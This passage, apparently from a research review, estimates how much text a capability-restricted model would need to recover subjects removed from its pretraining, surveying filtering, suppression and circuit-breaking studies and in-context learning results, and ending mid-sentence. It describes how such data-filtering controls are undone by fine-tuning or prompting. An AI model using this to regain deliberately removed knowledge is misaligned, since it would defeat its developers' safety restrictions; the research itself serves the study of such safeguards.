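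Later studies describe learning a fact as gradual. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how often each fact appeared. It treats recall as a curve that depends on the number of encounters, because a model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo's chance of recalling a fact rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. Going from 10 appearances to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

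In 2024 Gekhman and others fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models on questions and answers, some about facts it already knew and some about facts it didn't. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage, but the model then learned few of the new facts. A small fine-tuning set therefore draws out facts the model already knows before it teaches new ones, if it teaches them at all. Nearly all facts about society would be new to a restricted model.

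### Saying the same thing in different ways

A model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to use the fact in it. In 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one fixed biography, the models answered about 10% of the test questions correctly, even though they could reproduce the text. When each person had five versions with different wording and sentence order, the models answered about 97% correctly.

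*FictionalQA* (2025) shows how readily models memorise repeated text. It fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with web text. After repeated passes, the models could exactly reproduce the last 50 tokens of many of the invented documents, but of almost none of the similar documents left out of training. The models learned the invented documents quickly because the style was familiar. The style of a newspaper or a letter would probably be less familiar to a restricted model, which could slow its learning.

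Varied wording also protects facts that a model learned earlier. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model one fact and then ten more in sequence, using either repeated statements or varied examples. After learning the later facts from varied examples, the model could still use the first one more often than after learning them from repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

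In a longer run of twenty facts, the same study found 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. In these cases, the original statement still typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained from training. Relearning such facts might therefore take less training than learning them from scratch, but the study's probability figures don't measure that.

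If a collection of documents is small, another model can write variations of them. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang and others, 2024) tested this with 265 articles and stories totalling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each document and wrote new text about how they were connected, producing about 455 million tokens. After Llama 3 8B trained on the new text, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from about 39% to 56%, without access to the documents while answering. Training on the original documents alone didn't help.

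The expansion multiplied the text by 350, so counting only the human text a developer starts with would greatly understate the amount of training text. An accidental leak wouldn't usually include hundreds of restatements. Someone who wanted to teach a restricted model about people could produce them easily, but would need a second model already trained on the subject.

### Ten thousand facts about society

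Suppose a fine-tuning set states 10,000 separate facts about society in 20 tokens each. A restricted model would read 200,000 tokens in one pass through the set.

| Exposures per fact | Tokens for each fact | Tokens for all 10,000 | Equivalent in novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 2 million | 15 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 million | 154 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 million | 1,540 |

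At 100 exposures per fact, the estimated 9.5 million tokens in StarChat's fine-tuning dialogues could teach at most 4,750 such facts, even if the dialogues contained nothing else. At 1,000 exposures, they could teach at most 475. Real dialogues spend most of their tokens on other things and seldom repeat a fact, so StarChat probably learned far fewer new facts than that.

Storage would hardly limit the model. If each fact picks out one of 1,000 possibilities, such as which of 1,000 employers someone works for, it contains log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The whole list then contains about 100,000 bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model with a billion parameters could store about a billion bits if it saw each fact 100 times in training.

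### Why general rules may need less text

The calculation assumes that learning one fact doesn't help with the next. Regularities in how people behave are different, because one rule covers many cases. Every story in which someone acts on an outdated belief is another example of the same rule, whether the person is looking for keys or waiting for a cancelled train. A thousand such stories of 200 tokens each would give the model a thousand varied examples of one rule in 200,000 tokens, the same number as in a single reading of the list of facts.

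A rule can also contain much less information than a list. Choosing one rule from a million candidates takes about 20 bits, while the list takes 100,000.

But twenty bits is a theoretical minimum, and training may use data much less efficiently. Combining several facts to answer a question is a general skill too, yet Raghavendra and colleagues found that models kept getting better at it with more examples. Rules about people also have exceptions. Someone who gets bad news may cry, make a joke or change the subject, depending on the person and on who else is in the room.

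## How quickly does a filtered-out subject come back?

Some researchers have removed one subject from a model's pretraining data and then trained the finished model on that subject. These experiments give the only direct counts of tokens to parity, the amount of new text a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data. In a study of medicine, a filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, less than one novel. In a study of specialised biology, filtered models still hadn't caught up after 300 million tokens. Much of this difference probably comes from what the researchers measured.

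### Medicine

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of four sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They ranked the pages by medical content and removed the most medical ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. In a test sample, this filter caught 99% of the medical pages, but fewer than half of the pages it caught were medical.

They then trained each model on research articles from PubMed, a medical literature database, until its loss on other PubMed articles matched the unrestricted baseline's. The shares in the last column are calculated from the amount of pretraining data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

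| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to parity | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.0058% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0027% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0012% |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The largest filtered model matched the loss of its unrestricted baseline after reading about 100,000 new tokens, or one for every 200,000 or so that it had read in pretraining. The baseline had read about 4.1 billion tokens from the kind of page that the filter removed, which is 40,000 times as many as the filtered model needed.

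The share falls about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest, mostly because pretraining grew ninefold, so it doesn't show that bigger models learn medicine twelve times as efficiently. The number of new tokens fell only from 0.13 to 0.10 million. Even that drop may mean little, because it is smaller than one training step of about 41,000 tokens. The largest model caught up after two or three updates to its weights. The count also depends on the training method. With another common method, the smallest filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens.

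The filtered models started only slightly behind the baseline. Before training on any PubMed articles, the largest one had a loss on them only 0.21 higher than the baseline's, which means it gave each correct token, on average, about 81% of the probability that the baseline gave it. The baseline had also been trained on web pages and had no extra training on PubMed, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to research articles in general.

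### Lower loss without better answers

Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on nearly 23,000 medical questions, including some from the US medical licensing exam. They measured loss on the text of the correct answer because models this small often score close to chance. The table shows how much higher this loss was for the filtered models than for the unrestricted baseline.

| Parameters | Before reading PubMed | When PubMed loss reached parity |
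|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

When the filtered models could predict medical articles as well as the baseline, they were no better at answering medical questions than before. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model initially assigned each token of a correct answer about a quarter of the probability that the baseline did. By the time it matched the baseline on PubMed, that fraction had fallen to about a fifth.

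The models may have learned a little medicine that doesn't show up in these figures. Training on articles also made them worse at questions about other subjects, perhaps because they became less used to answering questions. Their loss on biology questions, for example, rose by 0.16 to 0.24. If this effect raised their loss on medical questions by the same amount, learning medicine lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13, or at most about a tenth of the original gap.

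### Training against the subject

*DETER* mainly tested a stronger method than filtering. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi took a step that changed the weights to make some of the removed medical text less likely. This raised the number of tokens needed to reach parity to 0.39 million for the smallest model and 2.09 million for the largest, about 20 times what the largest needed after filtering alone.

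The gap in medical answers also lasted longer for the suppressed model. At 521 million parameters, its loss on correct answers was still 2.32 above the baseline's when it matched the baseline on PubMed, compared with 1.54 for the model with filtering alone.

Two million tokens is still only about 16 novels, or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining, and the researchers call these amounts small in absolute terms. The method would also be awkward to apply to knowledge about people. Developers would have to give the model human text throughout pretraining to train against it, and nobody has tested whether the model would learn something about people from that text.

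### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu more precisely. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens, according to their classifier, a small model that labels text. Their filter for whole pages labelled 18% of pages as medical, but about half of the tokens on those pages were about something else. Removing whole pages therefore discards a lot of unrelated text and leaves medical text on many other pages. In the strictest version of their method, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the placeholder.

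To predict medical text only as well as a token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need one 7,000th of the computation used to train the filtered model. To match a model trained without the medical pages, it would need about one 30th of the computation used to train that model.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained bigger models on proportionally more text, so computation grew with the square of model size, and a factor of 7,000 in computation corresponds to a factor of about 84 in size. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would, and the page-filtered one about as well as a model with 330 million. The 22 million figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters.

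A large handicap from pretraining can take little text to remove, at least as measured by loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that the token-filtered model needed nearly nine times as much PubMed text as the page-filtered one to match the baseline. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at 1.03 billion parameters and found a ratio of only 2.2. They had set their page filter to catch nearly every medical page, which may have left less for token filtering to add. Their token-filtered model needed 0.23 million tokens, which is less text than two novels.

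Before any training on PubMed, the filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in subjects outside biology and medicine. They could still write fluently about health. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat and asked how adults usually get botulism. One filtered model answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media could all contribute, while the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food and named the bacterium. The filtered model's answer sounds like health advice but contains no medicine. It reflects the psychology that the filter left in, because Rathi and Radford didn't count psychology as medical.

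### Specialised biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and filtered out a narrower subject, specialised biology that someone might misuse, such as detailed knowledge of viruses. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of about 6,200 technical terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

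They measured knowledge with two sets of questions. The first was multiple choice and excluded questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the second, they left the options out of the prompt and checked which of four possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% |
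| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The researchers then trained the models twice on each of 24,453 papers about the removed subject. This took about 10,000 steps and totaled 305 million tokens, as much text as 2,300 novels. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this training.

According to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind *Deep Ignorance*, "resisted" means only that a filtered model's score stayed below the baseline's. The result puts tokens to parity above 300 million for these questions, but the models could still have learned a good deal of the subject. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training text.

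The filtered models most likely scored lower than the baseline because they lacked knowledge of the subject, rather than because the filter had removed documents that looked like exams. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the baseline and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that excluded the filtered subject. Both models improved by about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points.

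### Style first, facts later

The two results may differ because a model picks up a subject's style and vocabulary quickly, which lowers its loss, but learns the specific facts much more slowly.

The medical questions are the best evidence for this, because that comparison uses the same models and the same new text. Loss on articles reached parity but the answers didn't improve, so differences between the two studies can't be the whole explanation.

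The amount of text supports the same conclusion. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used average about 6,200 tokens each, so 100,000 tokens is only about 16 papers, which can't contain the answers to nearly 23,000 questions from across medicine. Even a model that learned everything in them would have lacked most of the facts, so the model must have lowered its loss in some other way.

The biology models had a much better chance to learn the answers, because the exam questions came from the same body of papers the models were trained on. But they saw each paper only twice, and a new fact may need a hundred or more exposures. Some facts must have appeared in several papers, but probably few appeared in enough papers to reach that number.

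Another result from *Deep Ignorance* suggests that familiarity with a subject's vocabulary can slightly raise exam scores. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would find the true facts harder to learn. Instead, training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the papers made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. If so, some of the improvement on such a test may not reflect knowledge either.

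The role of style is an inference, because nobody checked which tokens in the PubMed articles became easier to predict. Training a medicine-filtered model on physics papers and measuring its loss on PubMed would test it. If the loss fell nearly as far as it does after training on PubMed articles, most of the quick recovery would come from getting used to research papers, and medical vocabulary would matter less.

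Other differences between the two studies could also account for part of the 3,000-fold gap. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that brought each model to parity soonest, so their models may have learned more from each token. They tracked loss and stopped at 16 million tokens for the largest model, while O'Brien and colleagues tracked exam scores up to 305 million tokens. No experiment tracks both measures in one model over the whole range.

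### From medicine to people

The filtered models were much better prepared for their missing subject than a code-only model would be for people. They had been trained on billions of tokens of English, including biology. Both medical studies also kept text on psychology, public health and childcare, so the training data still included plenty about patients and doctors as people. To predict a medical article, the models mostly had to learn how new terms fit into familiar kinds of sentences.

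A code-only model would have been trained on less English and almost no text about neighbouring subjects. The gap between its loss on a novel and the baseline's would start well above 0.21, and it would probably need far more than 100,000 tokens to catch up. The true figure could be almost anywhere between 100,000 tokens and the best upper limit so far, the 180 billion tokens from Cohere's code-first model.

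Knowledge about people is also much harder to leave out than medicine. If 77% of educational web pages contain some medical tokens, the share that reveals something about people must be close to 100%. Even small amounts of leftover text can matter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French despite being trained on English pages with only occasional French phrases. A restricted model could learn something about people in the same way and so start closer to parity than its developers expect.

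The effect of the remaining text may also depend on when it appears in training. Rathi and Radford found that, in models with up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining than when it started at the beginning.

Training text about people is also much easier to find than text about specialised biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores on specialised biology, because they needed papers on that subject. The papers and exam questions came from a larger project that cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training text could be the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge. Almost any ordinary text, including those Wikipedia articles, could be used to teach a restricted model about people.

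Some kinds of knowledge probably return faster than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but little against general tendencies such as toxic language. They examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. When fine-tuned, the model picked up the unwanted behaviour almost as readily as an unfiltered one.

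Some facts about society, like the specialised biology, appear in few documents, so a restricted model might learn them slowly. One example is the name of the office that approves a factory's permit. A friendly or apologetic tone is closer to a tendency than to a fact, so the model might learn to sound sympathetic long before it could tell what was upsetting someone.

These studies didn't test reasoning about beliefs, which depends on a general rule and doesn't fit either group well. Their models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a filtered subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, could already use the missing biology when the prompt supplied it.

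## Can a few examples teach a subject the model has never seen?

### Looking up a missing fact

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use the missing biology when it appeared in a prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about that biology from the abstracts of 1,000 papers. They told it to write questions that experts could answer from memory, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered every question both with and without the abstract in the prompt.

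Given the abstracts, both the filtered models and the unrestricted baseline did well. An abstract is usually a few hundred tokens long, whereas the same filtered models had trailed the baseline on other questions about the subject even after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The result supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument, which they illustrated with the example of a tiger, that a prompt can supply knowledge that the weights lack.

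The test was easy in one respect, because each abstract contained the answer. If an abstract reports that a yeast protein stops working at 40 degrees, a model can give the temperature even if it hasn't learned what a protein is. Similarly, if a text states that an engineer is afraid of losing her job, a model can identify that fear, but it might not have learned that the fear could lead her to hide a mistake.

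O'Brien and colleagues partly blocked this use of the prompt with "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with this training were less likely to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. But the protection failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the missing biology. Circuit breaking also needs examples of the subject, so to use it, the developers of a restricted model would have to train the model on text about people.

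### Recognising a task and learning one

Finding a fact in a prompt is simpler than learning a new kind of task from it. To set a task, a user can put several worked examples in the prompt, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review with no label. The model then usually supplies the right label. It may have learned the task from the examples, or it may have learned it during training and used the examples only to identify which task the user wanted.

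In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so a review of a tedious film might be labelled "positive". This barely lowered performance in any of 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples helped mainly by showing the models which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called the two processes "task recognition" and "task learning" in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They used three versions of each prompt to measure the processes separately on 16 sets of classification problems, such as judging sentiment or detecting toxic language.

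| Version | Label after a glowing review | What the model can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition only |
| Abstract | "0" in some prompts, "1" in others | Learning only |

With random labels, the models did about equally well regardless of their size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 percentage points after eight examples. With abstract labels, more examples hardly helped small models but helped large ones a lot. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

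A restricted model can't recognise a task that it never met in training, so it would depend on task learning. Sixteen examples is probably too low an estimate of what it would need. The models in this study could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones and only had to learn which number stood for which. Two labels can be matched to two kinds of review in only two ways, so once a model detects the difference in tone, the examples need to supply only one more bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects new labels to concepts it already has.

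A similar test could show which concepts a code-trained model already has. Researchers could give it 16 short stories, labelled "0" if a character's belief is correct and "1" if it is out of date, and ask it to label more. If it succeeds, it probably learned the distinction from programs. If it fails, it may lack the concept, or it may not understand English well enough to follow the stories.

### What a model can infer from a prompt

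A model can often do more with text in its prompt than with the same text in its fine-tuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented information, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset had 3,600 examples describing fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model a description and had it choose from four names.

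The model got nearly every question right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on the same dataset. The fine-tuned model always preferred the names of other celebrities, whose descriptions had sometimes come first in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also built an imaginary world with 110 categories of animals and objects. They took its structure from the real world but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". They described this world in 2,200 short documents. A model that reads "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" should conclude that gruds are rony. Gemini drew such conclusions better when the documents were in its prompt than after it was fine-tuned on them, and it also handled reversed statements better from the prompt.

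The prompt was hardly better than fine-tuning when a category appeared in only one fact. That fact named the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. The fine-tuned model also did better than chance on reversed statements about this world, perhaps because other sentences in the documents pointed to the same answers. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model handled longer text less reliably.

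The researchers also combined the two methods. They put the documents in a language model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. In many cases the fine-tuned model then did better than a model with the documents in its prompt. A restricted model that learned well from prompts might be able to write its own training material this way from a small amount of human text.

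These results suggest that a few pages about people would affect a restricted model more in its prompt than in its training data. But Gemini had already learned English and been trained on a great deal of text about real dogs and other mammals, so the new facts were of a familiar kind. A code-trained model given its first text about jealousy would have much less related training to draw on.

### A model trained only on DNA

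A model can learn in context without having read human language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, found this in Evo2, a family of models trained only to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or by flipping each digit (0 to 1, 1 to 0). They wrote the strings in DNA letters, choosing at random which letter stood for which digit. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, flipping each digit turns AACCACAC into CCAACACA.

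Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, then a new string to transform. Given 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion parameters both got over 40% of the new strings exactly right. Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same amount. The largest model needed 16 examples to do clearly better than a program that always repeated the most common answer in the prompt.

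The longest prompts contained 128 examples of about 17 tokens each, or only about 2,200 tokens in total. But there are only 256 possible strings of eight binary digits, so the models saw half of all possible inputs in these prompts. They performed well above chance but still made many mistakes, which is slow learning for such simple rules.

Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, scored about 35% on the same exercise with random digits in place of DNA letters. Breslow and colleagues warn against concluding that Evo2 is the better learner. Evo2 had trained entirely on long strings of a few repeated symbols, which are rare in Qwen's training data, and Qwen did much better when the prompts used ordinary 0s and 1s.

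Pretraining also seemed to affect which rules each model could learn. Evo2 was relatively bad at rules that shift every digit one place to the right. On one such rule it was right half the time, while Qwen was always right. A shift of one letter in DNA can ruin a protein, so such shifts are very rare in the genomes that Evo2 trained on. Each model had only eight attempts at each rule, so this is weak evidence. If the result holds up, a code-trained model given a prompt about people would most easily learn patterns that resemble those in code.

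Breslow and colleagues left out tasks that depend on meaning, such as matching countries to their capitals, because they require prior knowledge of the concepts. No published test seems to require a model trained only on DNA, or strictly on code, to learn a language task or a social one from examples in its prompt. Neither Codex nor StarCoder would suit such a test. OpenAI made Codex, a code model introduced in 2021, by further training a GPT model that had already learned English, and StarCoder's training data included a lot of English.

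### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

The closest experiment goes in the opposite direction, from human text to code. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Digital computers didn't exist then, so Python should have been new to the model.

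Levine and colleagues put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and its score is the share of problems it solved at least once. This measure is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still solve a problem about 63% of the time.

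For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages that includes some code. They tested such pairs at a range of sizes. The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. The old-text models' correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

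The twins may lead partly because Talkie's training text came from scans, which are full of errors, and not only because they had seen code. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from standard scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie might therefore have learned Python better from its prompt if its old books had been transcribed more accurately.

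### The cipher

Talkie's most impressive answer was to a problem about a simple cipher. The problem includes a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it.

The encoder numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 and takes the remainder after dividing by 26, so that letters near the end of the alphabet wrap around to the beginning. For example, x is number 23, and adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, the number for c. A decoder has to subtract 5. For c this gives −3, which Python's remainder operation turns back into 23, or x. Talkie copied the body of the encoder and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign.

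Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the model could copy the rest of the function as it copies a repeated name in a novel, and it had 100 chances to hit on a useful change. Counting how often it swapped the same sign in problems where that was a mistake would show how much luck was involved. Also, people have used ciphers that shift letters since Roman times, so Talkie's training text probably described them, leaving the model mainly the notation to work out.

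Some later text also got into the training data, despite a filter meant to remove it. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some text about computers may have passed the filter too, so programming may not have been entirely new to the model. The leak also shows that a model can learn facts about society from text that a filter misses. Levine and colleagues don't say how much later text there was, so the number of tokens needed to learn those facts is unknown.

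### A hundred thousand repair jobs

Talkie can do some real programming after much more training. The Hugging Face user ricdomolm fine-tuned it on 100,000 transcripts of AI agents repairing software. The resulting model solved 4.48% of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, according to its page, *talkie-1930-coder*. Each task describes a real fault in a Python project, and the model has to find the relevant files and change the code until the project's tests pass.

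The same user gave the web-trained twin the same training and reported a score of 5.75% in *talkie-web-coder*.

| Starting model | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, trained on text from before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Twin, trained on web pages | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The gap is about six tasks, and most of it comes from one good run by the twin. In its other two runs, the twin solved the same number of tasks as Talkie did in its best two. So it isn't clear that the twin's earlier exposure to code still helped after fine-tuning.

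A hundred thousand transcripts is a lot of text, however. *mini-coder*, a project that trained other models on similar transcripts, reports that 400,000 of them contain about 5.5 billion tokens, or nearly 14,000 each. At that length, Talkie's transcripts would total about 1.4 billion tokens, as much text as over 10,000 novels. That is only about 0.5% of Talkie's pretraining text, but it is far more than would fit in a prompt and roughly 145 times the estimated size of StarChat's English dialogues.

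The transcripts are also unusually good teaching material. Each one shows an agent reading files, running commands and responding to errors, and Talkie was fine-tuned to predict only what the agent wrote. For a code-trained model to learn about people in a similar way, it would need a huge collection of conversations in which someone skilled works out what other people want and responds. Stray comments and issue threads would probably teach it much less per token.

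Such transcripts can even teach the skill to a model with no earlier training. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from random weights using only transcripts of coding agents. A model with 22.8 million parameters, excluding embeddings, solved 3 of 91 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34. These scores aren't directly comparable with Talkie's because the training data and task selection differed. But they raise the possibility that Talkie learned nearly all its programming from the transcripts and that its old books contributed little. Training a model of Talkie's size from scratch on the same 100,000 transcripts would test this.

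Talkie and its twin each solved only about one task in twenty, and scores this low could also hide an advantage from the twin's web pages. *mini coder 1.7b* reports 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 26.8% for one with 4 billion. Both of these models trained on 400,000 transcripts, four times as many as Talkie, and started from Qwen3 models pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. Their much higher scores suggest that broad pretraining, extra transcripts or both make a large difference.

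### Why old books are an imperfect mirror image

Old books prepared Talkie to learn Python better than code would prepare a model to learn about people. Arithmetic textbooks explain addition and remainders, recipes give instructions in order, and laws state what happens if a condition holds. Python programs use the same ideas in a different notation. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of numeracy and basic language understanding. It did worse on general knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

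Talkie had also learned a good deal about everyday life. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it on HellaSwag, which measures how well a model can predict what happens next in ordinary situations. Talkie scored 49.8%, slightly above the 48.8% of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019 trained on web pages. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 65.9%. The researchers' own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1914, scored only 36.1%.

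Even the material used to teach Talkie to converse was largely about people. Levine and colleagues drew its first practice questions and answers from sources such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and fable collections. An etiquette manual gives rules that a program could almost follow, such as when to reply to an invitation, and often explains whom a late reply would offend.

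Code teaches a model far less about people than English text teaches it about programming. A program might send a reminder when an invitation has gone unanswered for a week, but nothing in it explains why the host would be hurt. A model trained only on code would have to learn about that hurt, and the English words for it, from its prompt. Talkie's training had already covered most of the ideas it needed for Python, but it could still write only one-line programs and small edits.

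In another respect, Talkie had the harder test. A program with one wrong character usually fails, while a person will often overlook an odd phrase or guess what the speaker meant. A code-trained model might therefore start to influence people while it still understood them poorly, and the Python scores don't indicate how soon that would happen.

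## Is knowledge about people harder to learn from little data?

General rules about how people think and behave may take less text to learn than long lists of facts about society. Some human choices can be predicted from very little information. For example, a small model trained only on arithmetic produced numbers that helped researchers predict how people gamble. There is much less evidence that a model could learn with as little training why someone is offended.

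One view is that human behaviour is compressible, meaning that a short description accounts for much of it. People pursue goals with limited money, time and information. A model that has learned mathematics can already represent someone choosing the best option within those limits, so it might need to learn only a few more details, such as how much people dislike losing.

The opposite view is that behaviour depends on a great many particulars. Suppose a woman turns down a better-paid job because her former assistant would be her boss. To explain her choice, a model would have to learn something about status and embarrassment, which it could probably do only from a wide range of text.

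### Gambling and arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a model with 10 million parameters on nothing but equations. Each equation calculated the value of a gamble or a delayed payment. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

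An even chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, which would appear in the model's input as `0.5*100=+50`. For delayed payments, each year of waiting multiplies the value by a discount factor, which the researchers set at 0.85, so $100 in two years is worth 0.85² × 100, or about $72, today. Someone who only calculated would always take the option with the higher value. Real people often depart from these calculations, as when they prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, even though both have the same expected value.

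The training set had a million equations of at most 26 tokens each, or no more than 200 novels' worth. In one version, the researchers drew the probabilities and sums of money evenly from the whole range. In the other, they matched the probabilities to those that English phrases describe, which are mostly close to 0 or 1, and the sums to real debits from British bank accounts, which are mostly small.

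Zhu and colleagues then gave the trained model gambles and delayed payments from experiments with people. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict what share of people chose each option from the model's internal numbers for each pair. This step did use human data. As a check, they fitted the regression to 90% of the problems in each dataset and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The next table gives the share of the variation in people's choices that each method explained in the two largest datasets.

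| Source of the prediction | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Realistic numbers, no answers, scrambled signs | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Correct arithmetic, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Correct arithmetic, realistic numbers | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters | 54.0% | 89.9% |
| Small network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

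Learning to calculate helped far more than training on realistic numbers. Correct arithmetic with evenly spread numbers raised the score on gambles by 23 points over the untrained model, and realistic numbers added only about one more point. This matters for restricted models because the realistic numbers came from bank debits and English phrases, which contain information about people, and the model did nearly as well without them.

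The arithmetic model also predicted people's choices between gambles better than prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice. Prospect theory explained 51.5% of the variation in those choices, even though the researchers tested it on the same problems they had used to fit it.

Realistic numbers made more difference to the model's internal picture of probability. In prospect theory, people treat a probability p as if it were

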